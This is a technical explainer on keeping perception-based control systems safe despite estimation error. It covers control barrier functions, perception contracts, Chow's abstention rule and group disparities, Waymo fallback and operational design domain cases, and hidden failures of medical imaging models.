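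The term $L_b|u|$ matters when the effect of an action is itself uncertain. If an action adds 2 to $c$ per unit but $\varepsilon L_b$ is 2.5, each unit raises the margin by more than it helps. No action can then meet the condition unless the system is already safe without one. This gives a limit on the error that each state can tolerate. The condition can be met everywhere if the error bound at each state is below

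$$\max\left\{\frac{|b(x)|}{2L_b},\; \frac{a(x) + \alpha h(x)}{2(L_a + \alpha L_h)}\right\}.$$

An engineer can use this limit to decide where to collect training data. In Dean, Taylor and colleagues' model of the error, one part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training examples. If that part is 1 m divided by the square root and the rest of the error is 0.05 m, a state that tolerates an error of 0.25 m needs 25 nearby examples, and one that tolerates 0.15 m needs 100.

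The filter was tested on a simulated Segway, with a learned regression model estimating its tilt from camera pictures. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, but the filter with a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 kept it inside. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound. Each filter was run only once, so the test illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

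The theorem also assumes that actions have no upper limit. In the braking example $b$ is constant, so the theorem covers an error of any size, because it assumes the car can always brake harder. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car at 10 m/s with an estimate of 30 m can allow for an error of at most 6 m. With a larger error, no available action meets the condition. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles such limits with a backup controller that stays within them. The filter keeps the estimated state inside a reduced set, chosen so that the backup controller can still keep the true system safe. A more common workaround is to add a slack variable, which lets the filter break its condition at a high penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but the guarantee does not hold whenever the slack is used.

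### The lookup problem

The filter needs a value for $\varepsilon$. An error profile gives the bound at each true state, but the car has only an estimate of its state. Using the bound at the estimated state can fail where the error is largest.

Suppose that low sun blinds the camera close to the obstacle. The error can reach 8 m when the true distance is below 25 m, and is at most 1 m otherwise. The car is 22 m from the obstacle, but the camera reports 30 m. This error puts the reported distance in the range where errors are small, so the profile gives a bound of only 1 m. The filter then requires braking of 2.75 m/s², but the car needs 4.5 m/s². If the camera keeps reading 8 m too high, the car leaves its safe set after half a second.

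The repair is to consider every true distance that could have produced the reading:

| True distance | Error needed to read 30 m | Largest possible error there | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22 m | more than 8 m | 8 m | no |
| 22–25 m | 5–8 m | 8 m | yes |
| 25–29 m | 1–5 m | 1 m | no |
| 29–31 m | at most 1 m | 1 m | yes |
| Above 31 m | more than 1 m | 1 m | no |

The largest bound among the possible states is 8 m, so the filter requires the full 4.5 m/s². Using the largest bound always works if the profile is right, because the true state is one of the possible states. It is also less cautious than using 8 m everywhere, because for a reading of 40 m, the only possible distances are 39–41 m and the bound is 1 m.

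The largest bound can still be too cautious. Suppose the camera is instead poor at long range, with errors of up to 8 m beyond 35 m. A reading of 30 m could then come from a true distance of 29–31 m or 35–38 m. The largest bound is again 8 m, so a filter that uses it would brake as if the obstacle might be 22 m away, although it can't be closer than 29 m. A filter that keeps the whole set of possible states needs to brake at only 2.75 m/s².

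Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) encountered the same problem with conformal bounds in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*. Measuring errors repeatedly at one known state gives a bound on where the estimate will be, but doesn't give a bound on where the true state is. They calculate a bound at each point of a grid, take the largest, and add a term for states between grid points. The resulting bound holds wherever the car is, but it no longer varies with the state.

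The guarantee also weakens with time. If each control interval has failure probability $\alpha$, then $m$ intervals are all safe with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^m$. When each interval is safe with probability 99%, this lower bound falls to 37% after 100 intervals. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the noise is independent between intervals, which would be false when low sun affects many intervals in a row.

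### One action for every possible state

A filter that uses the whole set has to look for a single action that is safe in every possible state. This is easy for braking, because braking hard enough for the nearest possible obstacle is also safe if the obstacle is further away. Steering is harder, because if the obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, each swerve is wrong in one of the two cases, and the robot may stop instead.

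Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters using the whole set tend to be too cautious in this way. Filters that add a margin at the estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Their compromise takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the action, and calculates the effect of the action at the estimate alone:

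$$\min_{s}\,[a(s) + \alpha h(s)] + b(\hat x)u \ge 0.$$

Only the difference between $b(x)u$ and $b(\hat x)u$ can now make an accepted action unsafe. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the largest possible loss from this difference. If the action satisfies the condition with at least that much to spare, it is safe in every possible state. But when the robot needs to act and it is unclear which side the obstacle is on, steering alone can't pass this check. The method then avoids stopping by committing to one side without a guarantee.

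They also trained a network to replace the minimisation and reduce unnecessary caution. This version has no formal guarantee, but it guided a four-legged robot through a field of obstacles despite position errors that caused collisions when the robot used an ordinary filter.

### Perception contracts

All of these filters need a description, such as a perception contract, of the component's possible outputs at each true state. A contract must include every output the component really produces, and the system must stay safe whichever listed output it gets.

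In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) divide the states into cells and find a set of outputs for each cell. To find the centre of the set, they fit a linear function to the network's outputs in that cell, which captures the network's bias. They get the set's size from the safety requirement, by calculating how far an output can be from the centre before the controller makes an unsafe move.

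In the lane-keeping example, the steering rule shifts the car by half its estimated distance from the centre, and there is 0.55 m to spare on each side. If the network has no bias, an estimate made at the lane centre can be off by up to 1.1 m in either direction without the car leaving its lane in the next step. At the lane edge, the limit is 0.55 m.

A contract built this way is safe by construction, but the network's outputs may fall outside it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured how often a lane-detection network's outputs fell within the contract. The share was above 90% in some cells but very low near the lane centre, because of their stricter requirement that the car's tracking error never increase. Under that requirement, the steering rule can tolerate an error no larger than the car's distance from the centre, which means no error at all when the car is perfectly centred. They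 regard this as a minor problem in practice, since a centred car is in little danger.

With at least 300 pictures per cell, the true share in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share, with 90% confidence. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as the probability that the system is safe. The share depends on how they sampled the pictures, and it applies to single pictures, not whole runs.

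Contracts also depend on the weather. For a simulated drone swarm, *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) reports that the error bound grows with the distance between drones, and much faster in thicker fog. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses this dependence to search for conditions in which a system is safe. Its algorithm uses sampled data and the safety requirement to repeatedly adjust the contract and the range of conditions for an aircraft's automated landing.

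### From the estimate back to the state

A filter needs a list of the possible true states for each output, which is the reverse of a contract. The table for the 30 m reading is one entry in that list. An engineer can calculate the list from the contract or learn it directly from data.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned one for a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. They recorded 5,000 pairs of estimated and true pad positions, and trained a network to output an ellipsoid around each estimate. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position and ellipsoids that were too large. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high on the pad, using this procedure:

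1. Estimate the pad's position and calculate the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in the box, fly to its top centre and switch off.
3. Otherwise, fly to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measure again.

The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials. When it treated every estimate as correct, it missed the box in nine out of ten. This is clear evidence that the ellipsoids helped, although ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The procedure also isn't guaranteed to end, because a new measurement isn't always more accurate.

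The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun, Yang and Mitra increased the delay by lengthening the camera's buffer from one picture to five, the miss rate rose to 11%. The contract stopped holding because its ellipsoids, which were tight enough to be useful, left too little room for the added error.

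Their theorem bounds the miss rate on new data, but the bound is probably too weak to be useful here, so the measured miss rate is better evidence. One term of the bound is proportional to the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of recordings. The network has about 10,000 parameters, twice the number of recordings, so this term exceeds 100% unless changing the parameters barely affects the network's output.

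Learning the reverse list from data can also bring back the lookup problem. Suppose 999 of 1,000 recorded readings of 30 m came from a true distance near 30 m, and one came from 22 m in low sun. A set that contains the true distance 99% of the time can leave out 22 m. A list calculated from a correct contract would include 22 m, because the contract doesn't depend on how often the car visits each state.

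### Correcting estimates at run time

Miao and colleagues correct the camera's estimate at run time by replacing it with the riskiest of the possible states. They prove that this keeps the system safe if the contract is correct, the controller would be safe with perfect estimates, and any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps every less risky state safe.

This last assumption holds for braking but can fail for steering. One of their examples measures risk by the distance from the lane centre. Suppose the car may be anywhere from 0.55 m left of centre to 0.5 m right. The riskiest state is 0.55 m left, so the steering rule moves the car 0.275 m to the right. If the car was really 0.5 m right of centre, this move puts it 0.775 m right and out of its lane. The assumption is safe only when the possible states all lie on the same side of the centre, or when the action is gentle enough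 to be safe from either side.

Their tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect estimates, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with camera estimates. Of the other 45, the correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to the learned contract, whose sets contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. But the roads and weather were the same for all three controllers, so the controller evidently matters too, perhaps because it affects which states the car visits. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect estimates, so the correction didn't work simply by making the car much slower.

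### Unfamiliar obstacles

A contract or an error profile covers only conditions like those in its data. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) try to set the margin for unfamiliar inputs from an uncertainty score, which should be high when an input is unlike the training data. They find the largest ratio of error to score on familiar data. While the system runs, they multiply this ratio by the current score and use the result as $\varepsilon$ in the filter of Dean, Taylor and colleagues. The method resembles conformal prediction with normalised scores, but it uses the largest ratio instead of one with a chosen rank.

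They compared two scores. One is the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and measures how far an input differs from the training data in its effect on that network. The test vehicle was a simulated one-tenth-scale car with LiDAR that had to drive around an obstacle to a goal behind it. The network had trained on circles with radii of 0.1–0.5 m, and the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5–2 m. Each filter made 1,000 runs:

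| Result | Ordinary filter | Adaptive, SCOD | Adaptive, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Deadlocked | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stated range contained the true distance | – | 20.58% | 70.27% |
| Stated range contained the true angle to the obstacle | – | 54.35% | 99.99% |

The SCOD version never collided, even though its range for the distance was wrong almost 80% of the time. This is probably because the safety function, the angle by which the car points clear of the obstacle, isn't very sensitive to distance. For an obstacle with a radius of 1.2 m, mistaking 4 m for 5 m changes the angle by less than 4°, and mistaking 2 m for 3 m changes it by 13°.

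The margin is much larger than that. With the published settings, a car that isn't turning away from the obstacle must point clear of it by at least $\varepsilon$ radians. SCOD's average score on the unfamiliar obstacles was about 2.5 times its usual value, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.44, or 25°. This margin was too small to bound the error in the distance but large enough to prevent collisions in this task. The ensemble's score often rose at least tenfold, which gives an angle of about 115°. At that angle the car has to point away from the obstacle and can't reach a goal on the far side, which explains the deadlocks.

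The balance between these outcomes also depends on a few calibration points. Yun and Azizan left out points whose scores were more than one standard deviation from the average, because dividing an ordinary error by a tiny score gives a huge ratio. When they widened the limit to five standard deviations, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. There were still no collisions, so the collision rate alone would not have shown the difference.

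With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate for these obstacles and starting positions. In most of the ensemble's runs, however, the car got stuck. It passed the obstacle in only 337, and counting only those runs raises the bound to 0.9%. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot faced a cube in dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the adaptive filters, but it had no goal to reach, so a filter that made it stand still would also have avoided every collision.

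Yun and Azizan describe their results as empirical assurance because the theorem behind the filter doesn't apply. It requires the error to stay within $\varepsilon$, and the error evidently often exceeded $\varepsilon$ in these tests. They also used slack variables, limited the car's speed and turning rate, and estimated the slopes from samples. A conformal bound wouldn't restore the guarantee, since it requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The score also doesn't have to rise in proportion to the error, so an unfamiliar obstacle could get a low score and therefore a small margin. Tests on three shapes and one kind of fog can't show how often that would happen elsewhere.

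## Abstaining and handing over where error is high

When the AI component's error may be too large for any safety margin to cover, the component can abstain and hand over to a fallback, such as a person, a simpler controller or an emergency stop.

A component that can abstain has an answer rate, which is the share of cases it answers, and an error rate among those answered cases. Many papers call the answer rate coverage. For the run-time check on the taxiing aircraft's heading, the answer rate was 82.1% and the error rate was 24%. Neither figure is enough alone, because a component that answers only its easiest case may have an error rate of zero and still be useless.

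### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the component's best answer to input $x$ is wrong. Answering then costs $r(x)$ on average, so the component should abstain when

$$r(x) > c.$$

Choosing the option with the lower loss in each case, known as Chow's rule, also gives the lowest total loss. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied abstention in machines that read printed characters.

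With two possible answers and $c = 0.2$, the component answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. A network that outputs 96% when the true probability is 88% still correctly answers "yes", but one that outputs 85% when the true probability is 70% answers when it should abstain.

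The costs often depend on the state. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining, $c(x)$, varies with the input. If the cost of a wrong answer, $m(x)$, varies too, the component should abstain when

$$r(x) > \frac{c(x)}{m(x)}.$$

Suppose the harm from a wrong steering decision is scored at 100, from stopping on a hard shoulder at 1, and from stopping in a tunnel at 20. The car should hand over and stop when the error probability is above 1% beside the hard shoulder, but only when it is above 20% in the tunnel. If the probability is 5% in both places, the car should stop on the hard shoulder but keep driving in the tunnel.

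Some wrong answers are also worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) handles this by giving each kind of mistake its own penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. For a patient with a 10% chance of having the disease, the average penalty is 1.0 for answering "healthy" and 0.9 for answering "ill", so the component should abstain, even though "healthy" would be right nine times out of ten. With these penalties, it should abstain whenever the chance of disease is between 5% and 50%.

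### A fallback that also errs

Chow's rule treats abstaining as a fixed cost, but a fallback makes mistakes of its own. If $s(x)$ is the fallback's error rate in state $x$ and $k(x)$ is the cost of the delay and effort, the system should hand over when

$$r(x) > s(x) + k(x).$$

Take 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The component errs on 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones, which makes 9 + 41 = 50 errors. If it abstains on the hard cases, its answer rate is 90% and its error rate among answered cases falls from 5% to 1%. The total number of errors depends on the fallback:

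| Who decides the hard cases | Component's error rate among answered cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| The component | 5% | 50 |
| A fallback that errs on 10% of them | 1% | 19 |
| A fallback that errs on 41% of them | 1% | 50 |
| A fallback that errs on 50% of them | 1% | 59 |

The last fallback makes the whole system worse, although the component's own figures look just as good as with the others.

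The fallback's average error rate can be misleading, like the component's. Suppose a person makes no errors on easy cases and errs on 45% of hard ones. Their average error rate is 4.5%, better than the component's 5%, but handing them the hard cases raises the total from 50 errors to 54. If the person's time costs nothing, giving them the easy cases instead and leaving the hard ones to the component would lower the total to 41. An engineer therefore needs an error profile for the fallback as well.

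### Unequal effects on different groups

Most systems decide when to abstain by comparing the component's reported confidence with a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain. It then tends to miss the condition in patients who don't have a drain yet, who most need a diagnosis.

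On all five datasets, average accuracy among answered cases rose as the answer rate fell. The group with the lowest accuracy often didn't benefit:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to name the hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog adds that it never rose by more than ten points until the answer rate was so low that the estimates became noisy.
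- On pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge whether one follows from the other, halving the answer rate raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each answer, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. For two possible answers, they define confidence as

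$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to its answer. A probability of 50% has a confidence of 0, and one of 88% has a confidence of 1. With a threshold of $\tau$, the model abstains on every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The accuracy among answered cases is then

$$\frac{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + P(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}.$$

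Suppose that three groups have bell-shaped margin distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Answer rate with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps the two tails, which are confident right answers and confident mistakes. When the average margin is negative, the tail of mistakes is larger, so abstention leaves a higher proportion of errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves, and a wider class of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if the group starts at 50% or above and falls if it starts below. The worst group in the celebrity photographs started below 50%. The theorem doesn't cover the bird photographs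 and X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but its distribution had a long tail of confident mistakes.

The error rate falls by 73% in the first group in the table but by only 21% in the second. Jones and colleagues compare this with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. If the two groups are equally large, the second would have an accuracy of 77% under the random rule instead of 68%. On the real datasets, abstention by confidence also did worse than the random rule for the worst group.

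Jones and colleagues also measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer changes, but the results were similar. Changing the training with group DRO worked better. This method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. It made accuracy without abstention much more equal across groups. As the answer rate fell, the worst group's accuracy rose on every dataset, at about the rate of the random rule, with small gaps remaining on the bird photographs and X-rays. But group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so it can't help a group that nobody has thought of.

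### Confidence or a measured profile

A system can instead abstain wherever a measured error profile shows a high error rate. The profile comes from outside data, so it shows the component's errors at corners even when the component is confident. But it is cruder than good confidence scores. In the example with 1,000 cases, a system using the profile hands over all 100 hard cases, including the 59 the component would get right. With ideal confidence scores, it would hand over only the 50 wrong answers.

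The profile is also limited to facts that the system can observe. Jones and colleagues define their groups partly by the right answer, so at run time the system can check that a patient has no drain, but not whether the patient belongs to the "fluid but no drain" group. Suppose that 1,000 patients have no drain, 50 of them have fluid, and the model misses 30 of the 50 but makes no other errors. The error rate for patients without a drain is 3%, so a system with a penalty of 1 for any error and 0.05 for abstaining would answer them all. If the penalty for a missed case is 10, answering has an average penalty of 0.3 per patient, and the system should hand them all over. Using the right penalties can therefore protect a group that the system can't identify.

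Engineers can combine the two methods by measuring the error rate for each combination of state and confidence. Calinescu and colleagues do much the same when they measure a separate confusion matrix for each set of run-time check results.

Both methods can fail on an out-of-distribution input. A classifier has to divide its probability among the categories it knows, so it may give an unfamiliar object a familiar label with high confidence. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) cites experiments in which vision models made confident mistakes on unseen categories and on slightly corrupted images. A profile helps only if the unfamiliar feature is one of its variables. For example, if the profile has a cell for snow but no data for that cell, the system can treat the cell as unsafe and abstain.

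The system therefore also needs a test for unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. One common test uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. Such scores are only loosely related to the component's error, and Sinha and colleagues cite a proof that, in several settings, no method can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

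### Abstaining while moving

A car is still moving when it abstains, so it can't leave a decision waiting as a classifier can. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, takes one second to detect that its camera has failed, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 20 m before braking and 50 m while braking, for a total of 70 m. If the last good pictures showed only 60 m of clear road, the car can't stop in time unless it had already slowed to about 18 m/s before the camera failed.

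Sinha and colleagues build this requirement into the controller. They assume that some simple measurements, such as speed, stay accurate when the camera component fails. They define a recovery set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely using only those measurements. For a delivery drone, this might be every state in which it has landed away from a road, since landing wherever the camera fails could put it in traffic.

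Their method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step it works as follows:

1. It makes a normal plan, which uses the camera estimates to pursue the goal.
2. It makes a fallback plan, which uses only the simple measurements. For any camera error within a chosen bound and any expected disturbance, this plan must stay in the safe set and end in the recovery set.
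3. It requires both plans to start with the same action, and carries out that action.
4. If a monitor raises an alarm at the next step, it continues with the fallback plan it has already made. Otherwise it makes two new plans.

The normal and fallback plans share their first action, so the old fallback plan still works after the system takes one step of the normal plan. The controller also doesn't need the latest estimate, which may be wrong. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it has a fallback plan at the start and the camera error stays within the bound until the alarm. The error can be any size after the alarm.

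In one simulation, a drone had to fly over a road. One version kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. Another, which looked for a fallback only after its camera failed, crashed onto the road. Both had a perfect monitor, which no real system has.

### Calibrating the monitor

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a real monitor's alarm threshold. They record runs in which the true state is known and note the unfamiliarity score at the first moment in each run when the error exceeds the bound. By the rank argument, an alarm set at the tenth-lowest of 99 such scores has at most a 10% chance of missing the next failure. Each run contributes only its first failure, so the scores within a run can depend on one another.

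A low-quality score doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it causes more false alarms. If the scores are no higher during failures than at other times, the threshold has to be so low that the alarm sounds almost constantly. A useful monitor with a miss rate of at most 5% needs at least 20 recorded failures. If one run in ten contains a failure, collecting them takes about 200 runs.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the centre line of a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 pictures taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor with 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting, and with a permitted miss rate of 5% the monitor raised almost no false alarms. With a permitted rate of 10%, the aircraft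 never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would otherwise have failed.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires the same conditions and controller in calibration as in use. During the calibration runs, the true error has to trigger the fallback. The system can't return to normal driving after an alarm, so a brief shower that set one off would end the trip. The recovery set also has to be safe in reality. A stopped aircraft counts as safe in this simulation, but on a busy runway another aircraft might be about to land.

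### When many cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and overloaded the fallback used by Waymo's robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests rose sharply, a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

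An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and ten people can each answer 60 requests an hour. The cars make 500 requests an hour and the staff can answer 600. If a power cut makes each moving car ask ten times as often, 120 moving cars produce 600 requests an hour. The queue grows until the other 880 cars are stopped and waiting for help, with an average wait of about an hour and a half.

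The cost $k(x)$ in the handover rule therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting help. As the queue grows, each car should handle more junctions by itself. Waymo's remedy helps cars do this by giving them information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

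The standard term for a safe end to a trip is a "minimal risk condition". It comes from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the term needs a minimum standard, because Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. He writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane while waiting for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4.

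### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated vehicle to drive, such as certain areas, types of road, speeds and weather. The automated system should abstain from driving outside this domain, even if its confidence is high, so the states in which it abstains are set in advance.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers driverless operation in mapped areas of California on every type of road, at every speed limit and time of day, and in all rain and fog, but not when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car encounters conditions outside these limits, its software is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo can also impose temporary limits, for example around certain road features.

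Such limits work only if the car can detect when it has reached them. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some had driven into closed freeway construction zones, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software couldn't recognise these zones. In November, three cars entered another closed zone, and California barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. This limit is enforceable because a car's map shows whether it is on a freeway, but it also rules out many kilometres of road without any construction.

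New international rules require manufacturers to define these limits. The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It must also describe the operational design domain, monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems to the authorities, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The working group behind the rules has postponed work on remote assistance and on a common vocabulary for describing operational design domains (GlobalAutoRegs,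 *ADS IWG*).

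## Medical AI: error by patient, scanner and hospital

The maker of a medical model can also limit its use, for example to adult patients and certain scanners. But the factors that affect its errors are harder to list than road types and weather. They include the disease and its subtype, the patient's age, sex and other conditions, and the scanner and its settings. The hospital also affects the errors, because hospitals differ in which patients they scan, how they take the images and what they write in the records.

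One chest X-ray reading has almost no effect on the next patient's X-ray, so errors can't build up within seconds as they do in lane keeping, where every output changes the next camera image. Readings do affect later scans and the data used for later models, but over months or years. A missed tumour grows, so the patient's next scan shows a later stage of the disease. A flagged scan usually leads to more tests, and the results go into the records that developers use to train and test later models.

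Suppose that 100 women in a screening round have cancer, a model flags 80 of them, and only flagged women have a biopsy. The records then contain 80 cancers, all flagged, so the model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, appears to be 100% instead of 80%. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to classify the other 20 scans as healthy. The mistake becomes visible only when those women fall ill, so measuring a medical model's errors takes years of follow-up.

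### When better models do worse on most of the images

A hospital that chooses between models usually compares their average accuracy. Jarvis (2026), in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports research in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although their average performance there was high. The research paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim.

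Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormal finding in a chest X-ray. The models varied in architecture, settings and pretraining. The team trained them on images from four public collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Models that were more accurate on new images from the first four collections were usually also more accurate on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.85. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

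They then looked for a subset of the 71,433 images in which the pattern reverses. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(a,\, b(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $a$ lists each model's accuracy on the familiar collections, $b(s)$ lists its accuracy on the selected images, and $S$ is the target number of images. The second term keeps the selection close to that size. The researchers used 60% of the models to select images and 20% to choose among selections, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

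| Images selected | Share of all images | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random images | Correlation, most often misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

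The 75% in the news article corresponds to the row with 55,000 images. A figure in the paper gives the correlation for that row as −0.60. The images that models most often misclassified gave a strong positive correlation at that size, so the selected images aren't simply the hardest ones.

A negative correlation means that models with a higher average tended to do worse on these images. It doesn't show that the best model on average did worst on them, or how much worse the better models did. Suppose model A is right on 80% of the selected images and 60% of the rest, while model B is right on 79% and 90%. If the selected images make up 77% of the total, the averages are 75% for A and 82% for B. B is worse on the selected images, but only by one percentage point, and most hospitals would be right to choose it.

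The selection also uses the right answers. Suppose models A and B agree on 840 of 1,000 images, B alone is right on 100, and A alone is right on 60. Removing 41 of the images that only B gets right leaves 959 on which A is more accurate. Such a subset exists for almost any two models, so its size alone means little. The reversal also appeared in models that weren't used in the selection, which is better evidence because random errors could not produce it. It was weaker but still present when those models had different types of architecture. But the researchers didn't repeat the test on new patients, so a hospital can't assume that 77% of its own patients belong to such a group.

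They attribute the reversal to spurious correlations, which are clues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Differences in labelling might also contribute, because the collections followed different annotation guidelines. A model that had learned the conventions of the first four collections very well would disagree more often with the labels in the fifth. Salaudeen and colleagues softened their main claim between versions. The preprint's abstract says that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of combining unlike cases, and the published abstract says that it "can be".

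The selected images differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in how often they showed medical devices, and in some conditions of the lung lining. None of these differences is large enough for a hospital to recognise the affected patients. Selecting the images least like the training data didn't find the reversal either, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would probably miss it.

### Subtypes hidden inside a label

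Some groups are not identified in the data because one label covers several kinds of case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this problem "hidden stratification" and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

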